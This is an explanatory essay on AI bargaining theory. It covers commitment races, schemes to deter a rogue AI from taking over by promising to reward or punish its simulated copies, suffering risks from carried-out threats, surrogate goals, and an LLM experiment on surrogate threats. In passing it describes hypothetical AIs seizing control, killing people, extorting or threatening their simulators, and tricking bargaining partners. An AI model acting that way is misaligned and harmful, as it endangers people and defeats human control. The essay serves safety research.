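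Soto argues that greater intelligence may not help AIs avoid commitment races. As an AI gets better at Go, beating a human doesn't get harder, but beating a copy of itself does. He thinks bargaining between superintelligences is more like playing against a copy, because each side gets better both at finding agreements and at tricking the other into accepting less. Soto admits that the ability to find agreements might grow faster than the ability to trick, but says this assumption needs support. He thinks it is less likely than not that most superintelligences will be highly updateless in the same way and able to coordinate without commitment races.

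It is also unclear which agents would survive such conflicts. Soto compares an agent that always dares with a gambler who stakes everything on one estimate. Such an agent does very well against timid opponents but may not last long. An agent that always adapts avoids crashes, but others may gradually take most of what it has.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a compromise for agents that commit before they have thought of some important possibilities. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it adds it to its prior and checks whether its commitment still looks good by the revised prior. An AI that had bound itself to fight for the Nash solution could reconsider when it first heard of the Kalai–Smorodinsky one. Soto sees this as a way to choose safer partial commitments, but one that leaves the trade-off in place. Kokotajlo had raised a similar worry about commitments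 with exceptions. Choosing the right exceptions takes thought, and while thinking, an agent may discover an opponent that will threaten it regardless. Making an exception for that opponent would mean giving in to the threat.

### A solution and its author's doubts

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. An agent only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitments, and if it learns those by running a simulation, it can choose when to run it. Until then it can think as long as it likes, unless it uses so much computing power that others can no longer simulate it. A very simple agent might commit faster, but the paper argues that such agents are either too stupid to matter or the creations of cleverer agents, who are really making the deal.

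Two agents may still commit to incompatible demands, so the post proposes a way to limit the damage. Suppose each side wants 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's losses cause it to destroy a little more of the other's share, but the process settles with each holding 47%. The extra half point, which punishes the other side for punishing, is necessary because an agent could otherwise demand 70% at no risk to itself.

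The damage stays small only if the demands add up to little more than 100%. Under this rule, if both sides demand the same share, each loses three points relative to an even split for every point by which that share exceeds 50%. If both demand 60%, they keep 20% each, and if both demand two-thirds, they destroy everything. Kokotajlo's two AIs, with claims of 50 and 66.7 units, would keep 16.7 and 33.3 and destroy the other half of the matter. That is better than all-out war, but it is a large loss for a disagreement between two standard definitions of fairness.

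Within days of posting, the author lost some confidence in the solution. It works only if neither side accidentally forms an accurate picture of the other before committing, and on 13 April 2025 the author put its chance of working at 75%. Three days later, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception to its policy, giving in to any opponent that bound itself *without knowing* about the exception. This seems harmless, because an exception the opponent didn't know about can't have encouraged it to become stubborn. But if agents adopt the exception, those that bind themselves in ignorance win, so agents again have an incentive to commit first.

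A commenter offered the partial answer that if most stubborn opponents are former greedy agents that made themselves stubborn and hid the evidence, other agents will come to suspect all of them and refuse accordingly. This is close to Soares's argument about counterfeit fanatics and has the same gap, since it depends on how many of the stubborn agents are counterfeits. The author now claims only that the rule could stop a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

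### Absolute commitments

*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) models two players who can bind themselves, at a cost, to demanding a share of a surplus. Both get nothing if their demands are incompatible. When they bargain only once, any player that commits in equilibrium demands the whole surplus. When they bargain repeatedly and each agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, there are equilibria in which patient players lose almost nothing to conflict, provided that committing costs little. Simulation deterrence is much closer to the one-time case, because a rogue AI and its simulators have no earlier agreements to build on.

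In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study commitments that are irrevocable and can depend on what other players have committed to. They have in mind smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that no one can stop from carrying out their instructions. In their simplest example, one player chooses whether to give a coin to a second player, who can then trigger a nuclear annihilation that would kill them both. Normally the first player keeps the coin, because the second player's threat to retaliate if refused is empty. If the second player can make an absolute commitment to retaliate, it gets the coin.

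A more elaborate example resembles the third step of the race over simulations. A new British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders whether to retaliate if a nuclear attack destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read these letters and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letters call for retaliation. The prime minister can no longer deter an attack by promising to retaliate, because that promise would trigger the attack. If the prime minister had committed first, Britain could have imposed a similar condition on the enemy.

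Landis and Schwartzbach also examine when a third party can protect the victim with a "threat to the threat". In their example, one player forces another to comply by threatening to hand the decision to a third, who would choose the outcome the victim likes least. If the third player commits first, it can promise to choose something milder whenever anyone makes this threat, and the threat no longer works. If it commits last, the promise is useless, because the third player would be choosing against its own interests with nothing left to gain. Landis and Schwartzbach prove more generally that adding one more commitment at the end can't make a vulnerable game safe.

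Checking whether a game is vulnerable is computationally intractable in general, though there is an efficient method for two players who can see every move. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two published schemes for holding a buyer's payment until a sale is complete, and found that one is vulnerable. A seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that did arrive, and so to lose a deposit. The other scheme resists such attacks.

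### Commitments that depend on what others reveal

Commitments that respond to one another can also prevent conflict. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) proves that in any two-player game, a suitable set of conditional commitments can support every achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. The commitments are voluntary, and the game needs to be played only once.

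The commitments have to be designed carefully. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment, such as the text of an advertisement, rather than to the resulting action.

In the Chicken game above, both drivers could submit the rule "swerve if the other driver has submitted this same rule, and otherwise dare". Each then gets 3. A driver who submits anything else faces an opponent who dares, and can get at most 1. But other pairs of rules could equally support 5 for one driver and 1 for the other. If each driver submits a rule that gives itself 5 and dares unless the other accepts, they crash. The theorem establishes that good agreements are possible, but not which one the players should aim for, and this is what they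 compete over in a commitment race.

Some conflicts happen because one side can't safely prove what it knows. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is. The inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other country could then attack. So it keeps the inspectors out. The other country underestimates its army and offers too little territory, and the two countries fight.

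In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each side can make both its actions and its disclosures depend on the other side's commitments. The strong country can then admit inspectors only if the other country has bound itself not to exploit what they find. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support every efficient outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect if the others tried to punish it. They describe this as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and say that current systems lack the necessary abilities.

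In simulation deterrence, only the simulators have that kind of access. The real AI has nobody to inspect, so it has to work out from general reasoning what people in another future would have committed to and whether they would have left themselves a way to back down.

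## How much suffering carried-out threats could cause

If a threat fails and the threatener carries it out anyway, someone is hurt for nothing. *Research priorities for preventing threats* calls this one of the most plausible ways in which a suffering risk, or s-risk, could arise. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, reserves the term for suffering that exceeds today's total by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming doesn't qualify, even though the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to DiGiovanni in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. A few hundred suffering copies of a rogue AI would also fall far short of that threshold, so the risk depends on what could increase their number.

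### Suffering as a by-product and suffering on purpose

Baumann divides s-risks by their cause. An incidental s-risk arises when the most efficient way to reach some goal causes suffering as a side effect, as in factory farming. An agential s-risk arises when someone intends to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred of another group, a desire for revenge, or the wish to force an opponent to yield. A natural s-risk, such as wild animals suffering on many planets, arises without any agent causing it.

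A threatener gains from the target's misery because it puts pressure on the target, whereas a farmer gains nothing by making a hen more miserable than cheap eggs require. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* uses a "threat ratio", the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener. If Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000 and pressing it costs her $500, her ratio is 20. If pressing it cost her $10,000, the ratio would be 1 and Bob would have little reason to believe her threat. A threatener who can choose between punishments will therefore look for the one that hurts the target most for each dollar spent. If the target is an AI that serves human preferences, Baumann expects the threat to consist of the most effective violations of those preferences, such as killing people (*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*).

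Two things can limit the size of a threat. A larger punishment usually takes more resources to carry out, so the threatener has more to lose, and a target that hides its values makes the most effective punishment harder to find. Neither would protect a simulated AI much. Its simulators would have the resources of a successful civilisation, and an extra year of punishment would use very little of them. They could also study the AI's goals directly.

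### From the promise to the punishment

Successful deterrence requires no punishment. If the promise persuades a certain kind of AI to spare humanity, it also persuades its simulated copies. The simulators then only have to run the copies and keep their side of the bargain. If that kind of AI ignores the promise, a successful humanity has to either punish the copies or show that it was bluffing.

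*Research priorities for preventing threats* explains that threats ought not to be carried out if both sides predict each other perfectly. A threatener who foresees a concession never has to punish, and one who foresees a refusal doesn't make the threat. A commenter replied that a threatener might choose not to read the target's source code, so that it couldn't be deterred by a refusal. People who make a simulation promise today are in a similar position, though not by choice, because they can't predict a superintelligence. Their successors will find out how it behaves by running the copies that their predecessors promised to punish.

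By then the punishment can't help anyone, since any lives that the promise might have saved are in a future where humanity lost control. The simulators also learn little from most of the runs, because copies that start from the same state in the same world will behave alike, and they can predict the rest from the first refusal. They would run the others only because the promise called for a large number.

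### How many copies humanity would punish

When humanity's chance of success, *p*, is 0.1, it takes 891 copies to make an AI that counts copies 99% confident that it is one of them. If every AI of this kind refuses, humanity punishes 891 copies if it succeeds and none if it fails, which is about 89 in expectation. These are the figures for other values of *p*, with the same target of 99%:

| Humanity's chance of success | Copies punished if it succeeds | Copies punished in expectation |
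|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99 | 49.5 |
| 10% | 891 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 9,801 | 98.0 |
| 0.1% | 98,901 | 98.9 |

As success becomes less likely, the number of victims in a successful future grows without limit, but the expected number never reaches 99, because such a future becomes rarer at almost the same rate. Someone who judges the promise in advance by its expected harm can therefore mostly ignore *p*, but it matters to a survivor who has to keep the promise, because the actual number of victims depends on it.

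The number of possible AI designs matters more. If the simulators know how likely each design was, they can divide the 891 copies among the designs in proportion, and the total stays the same. If they don't know, they may run 891 copies of every design they can't rule out. With a thousand designs, that means 891,000 punished copies in a successful future and 89,100 in expectation.

Simulators could make do with fewer copies by punishing each one more severely, but that doesn't reduce the total. Suppose a real AI gains *G* by attacking, and each copy that attacks loses *T* through punishment, with both measured by the AI's own goals. An AI that counts copies and decides case by case holds back only if

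*pNT* > (1 − *p*)*G*,

where *N* is the number of copies. If *p* is 0.1, then *NT*, the total amount of punishment, has to exceed 9*G*. The simulators could threaten nine copies with a loss slightly greater than *G*, or 891 copies with slightly more than a 99th of *G*. Under the self-sampling rule, extra copies add nothing to the AI's confidence, so each copy would have to lose more than 9*G*. Either way, the threat has to grow with the prize, and an AI that hopes to take over the reachable universe expects an enormous prize.

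### Frustrated goals and felt pain

This calculation measures how far the punishment sets back the AI's goals, which may have nothing to do with suffering. Nelson's AI loses its calculation when someone switches it off, but it might feel nothing. A copy might also be in agony while making progress toward its goals.

It is uncertain whether a copy can suffer. DiGiovanni says that under some theories of consciousness, digital minds might be able to suffer, depending on how they are built, but that philosophers dispute this. Baumann points out that animals evolved to learn from pain, which suggests that negative signals might also make artificial learning more efficient, and that sufficiently complex learners might be able to suffer. A developer could try to build a mind that doesn't suffer, though nobody knows how difficult that would be. Simulators can't do this, because they have to reproduce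 the AI that might have arisen. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* adds a strategic reason to simulate sentient AIs. If simulators refused to, a real AI that was sentient would know that it wasn't in a simulation.

How much suffering a threat involves also depends on what its target cares about. The most effective threat against an indifferent paperclip maximiser would be to destroy paperclips, which hurts nobody. Against people, or an AI that shares their compassion, it would involve pain, which is why the simulated AI in one of the earlier scenarios threatened its human simulators with torture to get paperclips. Nelson's scheme is aimed at the kind of agent whose punishment is least likely to require suffering, but a general practice of making threats through simulations would also reach the agents whose punishment requires the most. *Factors of extortion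 scenarios* notes that persuading others to share one's values has a related drawback, because it makes extortionists more likely to target them.

### The people and animals around the AI

A convincing simulation would need people, animals and a history as well as the copies, because a young AI that can take over the world would notice if the rest of the world were missing. If each of the 891 simulations contained a full modern Earth, together they would hold about seven trillion people, and their farms would slaughter about 62 trillion land animals in every simulated year.

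If those beings were as sentient as their counterparts on Earth, the simulations would contain nearly a thousand times as much suffering as the present world for as long as they ran. If humanity's chance of success were 0.1%, there would be almost 100,000 such Earths, easily enough to pass Baumann's threshold. This suffering would be incidental, since nobody would want it, and it would occur even if every copy behaved perfectly and the simulators never punished anyone. Baumann and DiGiovanni both list detailed simulations as a possible source of incidental s-risks, and DiGiovanni adds that the people running them might leave the suffering in to keep the simulations accurate or to save effort.

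The amount of suffering depends heavily on the details of the scheme. Nelson would stop the copy when it was about to decide humanity's fate, so the simulated people would not live through an attack, though they might vanish along with the simulation. Matolcsi's simulators have to watch for longer, because the reward depends on how the AI treats people after it has taken over. Matolcsi accepts that even an AI that means to cooperate might kill many people while taking over, since being the first to gain control is worth more to it than the planets it would forfeit. If computers could not produce a convincing world, Matolcsi would fall back on physical planets where life evolves until it builds an AI. The animals there would be real, and the experiment would include all the predation, hunger and disease in their evolutionary history.

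### Matolcsi's rules for simulators

Matolcsi proposes as a basic rule that every being created in these simulations should eventually be glad to have been created. The simulated humans and animals should preferably be "p-zombies", which behave exactly like conscious beings but feel nothing, or characters played by consenting actors from outside the simulation. If the AI would see through this, the simulators should give the simulated people an afterlife good enough that even those who suffered badly end up grateful to exist. The simulators can't replace the AI with an actor, so they have obligations to it even if it refuses to cooperate. They may not owe it eternal life, but it too should end up satisfied to have been created. An AI that earns planets should not be allowed to use them to torture sentient beings.

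These rules would prevent most of the suffering described so far if simulators could follow them, but nobody knows whether p-zombies are possible. A superintelligence might examine human brains closely, and a simulated brain detailed enough to pass that examination might be conscious for the same reasons a real one is. Using actors would avoid this problem, but each Earth would need about eight billion of them. The simulators would then have to rely on the afterlife to compensate people, and Matolcsi concedes that not everyone believes every harm can be compensated. A woman who watched her children die in a simulated takeover might be happy for a million years afterwards and still have a complaint against the people who arranged it. If she were grateful, it might be only because the simulators had designed her afterlife to make her so.

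The rule also fits badly with some of Matolcsi's proposals. Uncooperative AIs that want above all to survive would have at most a 25% chance of escaping shutdown, and it is hard to see how those that are shut down would be satisfied with having been created. Matolcsi also suggests tampering with a copy's reasoning so that it underestimates humanity's chance of success, which would teach real AIs to distrust their own low estimates, but feels conflicted about whether simulators may interfere with a mind they have made. A further proposal is to simulate civilisations less coordinated and less prepared than ours, so that the AI suspects more competent ones exist elsewhere, but the simulators would then be choosing to create unluckier worlds than they had to.

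Matolcsi's rules would restrain only the people who accept them. Matolcsi hopes for a future with enough individual freedom for a small minority to pay for the simulations itself, whatever the majority thought. Unless the law prevented it, the same freedom would let another minority run harsher simulations. A few sadists or zealots with no interest in deterrence could cause more suffering than everyone who followed the rules.

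### The paradox of deterrence

Suppose humans knew that torturing a copy would be wrong, but that sincerely intending to do it might save humanity. Philosophers argued over this kind of case during the Cold War. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by truly intending to retaliate, because its enemy would detect a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong. It would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but it would also kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might destroy the human race.

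Most people accept what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. A man who plans a murder, and fails only because the victim dies of a heart attack first, seems as bad as a murderer. Kavka thinks the principle fails for deterrence. An intention normally matters because it leads to an act, but a deterrent intention is useful because of its effect on someone else, and if it succeeds, the act never takes place. A nation can form the intention without any desire to carry it out. Kavka concludes that when the stakes are high enough, it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil.

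He derives two further paradoxes. A rational and morally good agent can't form the intention to retaliate, because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to when the time came. Such an agent may therefore have a duty to corrupt itself, for example through a re-education programme that leaves it caring more about revenge than about innocent lives.

Anthony Kenny resolved the conflict by holding that forming the intention to retaliate is wrong. David Gauthier held that if forming it is right, so is carrying it out, which is close to the reasoning behind policy selection. David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He saw no inconsistency in approving of the intention and condemning the retaliation, since they are different actions on different days. He thought the people who stand ready to retaliate are a mixture of good and evil, and that nobody needs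 a single verdict on them.

On Kavka's and Lewis's view, the humans of 2050 ought to break a promise to torture copies, even if their ancestors were right to make it. An AI that expects the survivors to be decent and rational can work this out. Nelson's "credibility gap" is that people lose the will to punish once they are safe, and on this view good people *should* lose it. Kavka's remedy of self-corruption would be especially dangerous here. A nation that has corrupted itself and then suffers a nuclear attack has little power left to misuse, but the humans who would have to punish copies will have succeeded and may control a large part of the universe. Baumann counts sadism and the desire for retribution among the main sources of agential s-risks. A civilisation that cultivated these motives to make one promise believable could not be sure that they would affect nothing else.

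Simulation deterrence also fails several of Kavka's conditions. The intention must be very likely to work, but Nelson gave his scheme only a small chance. The risk of having to do something evil must be small. Reliable nuclear deterrence keeps that risk small, but if rogue AIs ignore the promise of punishment, the chance that humanity will have to punish copies equals humanity's own chance of success. At 10% that is already a substantial risk, and at 90% the punishment is very likely. Finally, there must be no harmless alternative. Lewis stresses that the paradox disappears if a better means of dissuasion is available, and Matolcsi's offer of planets may be one.

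### Whether a small chance of saving humanity is enough

A consequentialist can set aside the puzzle about intentions. McMahan (1985) points out in *Deterrence and Deontology* that anyone who judges policies by their results will weigh an intention like any other factor, by what it causes and how likely that is. McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence, but he found it bizarre to object that the policy corrupts the officials who run it, when the people with most to fear are those who would die if it failed. In simulation deterrence, the people with most to fear are the copies and whoever shares their world.

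Let *d* be the chance that the AI gives in, *V* the value of saving humanity and *H* the harm done for each copy that humans punish. The promise does more good than harm in expectation if

(1 − *p*)*dV* > *p*(1 − *d*)*NH*.

Suppose again that *p* is 0.1 and *N* is 891, and that the promise has only a 1% chance of working. It is worth making if saving humanity matters more than sparing 9,801 copies. If *V* is eight billion lives, the promise is worth making unless the harm to each copy is worse than about 800,000 human deaths. Switching off a computer is nowhere near that bad, so the consequentialist defence of Nelson's mild version is strong, at least if nobody else in the simulation gets hurt.

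The result is very different if the simulated people are conscious and the simulators let each attack continue to the end. Every refusal then kills about eight billion simulated people. If their deaths count as much as real ones, *H* is at least as large as *V*, and the promise does more good than harm only if *d* is above 99%. (This threshold equals the AI's confidence that it is a copy, because both depend on the proportion of these worlds that are simulated.) Giving the simulated people a good afterlife would reduce *H*, and making them p-zombies would remove the problem, so the consequentialist case depends more on how the simulators treat bystanders than on how they treat the AI.

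Very long or intense torture could have the same effect without any bystanders. For people who give suffering special weight, less torture would be enough. DiGiovanni describes views on which no amount of good can make up for adding to the most intense suffering. On those views, a promise of torture could be justified only if it also prevented at least as much suffering of that kind.

The formula also leaves out that the promise could lead to counter-threats and a race to make binding commitments. And it compares the promise only with doing nothing. An offer of planets with the same 1% chance of working would save as many lives in expectation, without anyone having to punish a copy for refusing.

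### Turning an agent's goals upside down

If a copy feels nothing and no bystander suffers, objections based on suffering do not apply. Matolcsi's objection, a version of the golden rule, is to making the world worse by another agent's standards. It would still apply, though the offence would be more serious if the agent were sentient.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* offers a strategic reason for a similar rule. An updateless agent may consider that, before it knew anything about its situation, it was as likely to be the target of a threat as to make one. If its choices are correlated strongly enough with those of others, its best policy is never to extort anyone, even when it is in the stronger position. This gives human civilisations a reason not to extort one another, since they are likely to reason alike. The reason is weaker when the target is a rogue AI, whose decisions may have little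 in common with theirs.

The rule can't require people to help with every goal. An AI trained on human data might want something cruel, and giving it ten planets would then be an atrocity. Matolcsi would look for a substitute that both sides could accept. If an AI loved fox-hunting, it might get 30 planets with robot foxes that feel nothing, instead of ten with real foxes. Refusing to supply real foxes frustrates the AI's goal, but it isn't an attempt to pressure the AI by making the world worse by its standards.

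People who care only about suffering might prefer threats such as destroying paperclips to all others, because carrying them out hurts nobody. Some proposals for deflecting threats rely on this.

### How likely such outcomes are

Researchers who take s-risks seriously are reluctant to put numbers on them. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in its profile *‘S-risks’* that it doesn't know how likely they are, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. DiGiovanni agrees that the worst cases are unlikely, noting that few agents want suffering for its own sake and that there is no direct evidence of suffering on such a scale. But technology keeps increasing how much suffering a powerful agent could cause if it had a reason to, and slavery and factory farming show that people will tolerate a great deal of suffering when it is useful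 to them.

None of these judgments is specifically about simulation deterrence. Baumann warns that all the scenarios described so far might make up only a small fraction of the total risk, and that vivid examples tend to seem more representative than they are. *Research priorities for preventing threats* leaves open whether threats are the most likely route to a very bad future or too unlikely to matter much. It also asks how much of the expected harm comes from extortion and how much from retaliation, and how the harm divides between threats made by humans and by AIs, and between threats against humans and against AIs.

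## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements: making a carried-out threat harmless

An agent that can't be sure of preventing threats can still try to limit the damage when someone carries one out. One way is to adopt an extra goal whose failure does no real harm, and get threateners to target it instead. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflict between AIs. Baumann published the first account in 2017 and coined the name "surrogate goal". Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

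### The platinum sphere

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. Alice therefore changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob learns of this and threatens to make the sphere instead. If Alice pays, she loses the same amount of money as before. If she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

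In the earlier threat game, the gain comes from making carried-out punishments harmless. The victim loses 10 if it concedes and 50 if it is punished, and the threatener loses 2 when it punishes. Suppose the victim concedes 80% of the time and the threatener always punishes a refusal. On average, the threatener gains 7.6 and the victim loses 18. Now suppose the threatener switches to a harmless punishment but still loses 2 when it carries it out. If the victim still concedes 80% of the time, the threatener still gains 7.6, but the victim loses only 8.

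The victim still gives in as often as before, so a surrogate goal does nothing to stop extortion. It makes a carried-out threat harmless only if the threatener has a reason to target the surrogate goal instead of the victim's original goals, which depends on several conditions.

Bob has to believe that Alice really cares about the sphere. If he thinks she is pretending, he will threaten her life as before. Once Alice has the new goal, she has a reason to hide it, because she now dreads the sphere, so it is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it. She also can't easily prove through her behaviour that she has the goal. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people judge what others want by what they spend effort on, but a good surrogate goal shouldn't take any effort away from the original ones. AIs may have an advantage here, because their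 makers could build in the goal from the start and let others inspect it.

Making the sphere should also be about as hard for Bob as killing Alice. If it is harder, he will go on threatening her life. If it is easier, perhaps because murder is illegal and making a sphere is legal, Alice becomes a more tempting target. Baumann also warns against choosing a surrogate goal that makes threats less profitable, because threateners might punish Alice for adopting it and would target her original goals. Keeping the two equally hard is difficult because the price of platinum may change and threateners have different resources.

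Finally, Alice has to give in as often as she did before. If she is less willing to pay to prevent the sphere than to save her life, Bob has a reason to go back to death threats. If she is exactly as willing, and both threats cost Bob the same, he has no reason to prefer either. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, suggests that Alice could respond to the sphere threat as she would to a death threat that costs Bob slightly more, so that he saves a little by choosing the sphere.

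Even then, Bob might threaten both at once to put more pressure on her. Baumann proposes making larger spheres worse than smaller ones, so that a threatener who wants more pressure can threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

Yudkowsky thought the idea failed because the new goal would be unstable. Alice now cares about spheres, so she has a reason to protect herself with yet another surrogate goal, or to delete the first one. Baumann replies that she could bind herself not to change her goals again, though it isn't clear how. An updateless agent avoids the problem because it doesn't have to change its goals. If the best policy is to respond to threats about spheres as if it cared about them, it follows that policy.

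### The threatener's private costs

In practice, Alice may not know which threat Bob would lose less by carrying out. Baumann models this by giving the threatener a payoff of θ<sub>O</sub> for carrying out a threat against the original goal and θ<sub>S</sub> for carrying out one against the surrogate. Only the threatener knows these values, and it threatens the surrogate whenever θ<sub>S</sub> is higher.

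Let *p* be the chance that the threatener carries out its threat and *T* the harm if it hits the original goal. The surrogate goal then saves the victim, on average,

*pT* × P(θ<sub>S</sub> > θ<sub>O</sub>).

But a threat that is cheaper to carry out gives the threatener a stronger position. Baumann assumes that the two sides settle on the Nash bargaining solution, in which case the victim's average loss from this is

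*α* × E[max(θ<sub>S</sub> − θ<sub>O</sub>, 0)] / 2,

where *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is.

Suppose both payoffs vary independently along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate is on average better for the threatener by *µ*. The formulas then give these results:

| *µ* | Threats that shift to the surrogate | Bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28*α* |
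| 1 | 76% | 0.60*α* |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03*α* |
| 4 | 99.8% | 2.00*α* |

If the victim knew the threatener's costs, a tiny advantage for the surrogate would shift every threat to it. When those costs are private, the victim has to offer a larger advantage and accept worse terms. Raising *µ* from 0 to 2 is worthwhile only if *pT* is more than about 1.8*α*. If threateners carry out 5% of their threats and *α* is 0.5, *T* must exceed about 18 standard deviations of the threatener's costs. A surrogate goal is therefore a poor defence against petty extortion, but it works much better against threats of severe harm.

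### Teaching language models to mind burning money

The first experiment with surrogate goals appeared in April 2026. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat. Burning money is a convenient surrogate because its cost is easy to match to that of the ordinary threat. A rival who would have spent $100 on attack ads can burn $100 instead.

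They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner called David buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to pay money to spread damaging rumours about him, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

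By default, some models seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions until the models responded to ordinary threats in more varied ways and were less likely to give in to pointless ones.

They then compared four methods:

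- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, taught a model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer the ordinary versions.
- Three-step scaffolding used a program to call the model three times, each time without showing it the earlier conversation. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten scenario.
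- A variant of the scaffolding used a model with special training for the rewriting step.

The separate calls matter because a model told that the threat is only to burn money may refuse the demand because nobody will get hurt. The last step of the scaffolding gives the model only an ordinary threat.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, followed closely by scaffolding. The simple prompt did much worse and changed how models responded to ordinary threats.

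A surrogate goal shouldn't affect anything else the agent does, so the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. Scaffolding changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by slightly over 5% when models could reason step by step, and by more than 10% when they couldn't. Scaffolding has an advantage by design, because the model answers the original question if the first step finds no surrogate threat.

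These figures come from old models of the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. Oesterheld and colleagues did their fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 in April 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that its scaffolding results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems, though the reason for separating the three steps should still apply.

A more basic limitation is that the experiment included no threatener. It shows that a model can treat two threats alike, but a surrogate goal protects its owner only if real threateners notice this and switch to the surrogate threat. The models were also limited to giving in or refusing. A business facing attack ads might run positive ads, but there is no obvious equivalent when a rival burns money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests measure how much other agents can extract with each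 kind of threat.

### Improving every outcome at once

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off however they would have played the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the concept in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* for people who send representatives to play on their behalf. It is useful when players can't agree on what would happen without a deal, because it doesn't require them to settle who is right. In Chicken, for example, if each driver expects the other to swerve, each expects a payoff of 5, and no compromise can give both of them that much.

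In Oesterheld and Conitzer's method, the players give their representatives different goals from their own, so others need to see how the representatives make decisions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead uses promises that anyone can check afterwards. The players first play a "token game", in which they write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. These moves have no meaning of their own, but the players have made binding promises to take particular actions in the real game depending on the result.

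Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, apply this to the version of Chicken in which a crash gives each driver −9. They give the second driver an additional move, Concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second driver nothing. The second driver always does better by swerving, so nobody expects it to concede, but the drivers can use the move in an agreement. Their agreement turns every payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5:

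| Tokens | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers promise to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second driver concedes and receives 3 from the first |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second driver concedes and receives 5 from the first |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second driver concedes and receives 4 from the first |
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They pick at random between crashing and both swerving |

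For the last row to average −2, they have to crash five times in 12. If they could also commit to destroying money, they could both swerve and destroy 5 each, which gives the same payoffs without a crash.

Halving every payoff and adding the same amount to each doesn't change which move is better against any given opponent. Daring is still the better move only if the other driver dares less than one-sixth of the time. If both drivers dare exactly one-sixth of the time, each one's expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. If both overestimate their chances and always dare, each gets −2 instead of −9.

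This assumes that players ignore any move that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The players must also be able to make a joint binding commitment before the game starts, make payments, and draw lots that both can trust.

Without the extra move, payments between the drivers aren't enough. When one dares and the other swerves, their payoffs add up to 6, the most they can get in total, so neither the 5 nor the 1 can rise without the other falling. To preserve the structure of the game, any change must multiply all of a driver's payoffs by the same number and add the same amount to each. A change like that can't keep both the 5 and the 1 the same while improving the −9.

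The drivers can get around this by selling an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both tokens are Dare. They then always swerve in reality and use payments to reproduce the original results. After two Dares, each pays the buyer 12 and ends up with −9, but nobody crashes. If each driver dares one time in six, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Splitting that price raises each driver's expected payoff from 2.67 to 3. The buyer takes an ordinary gamble and must be unable to influence how the drivers play.

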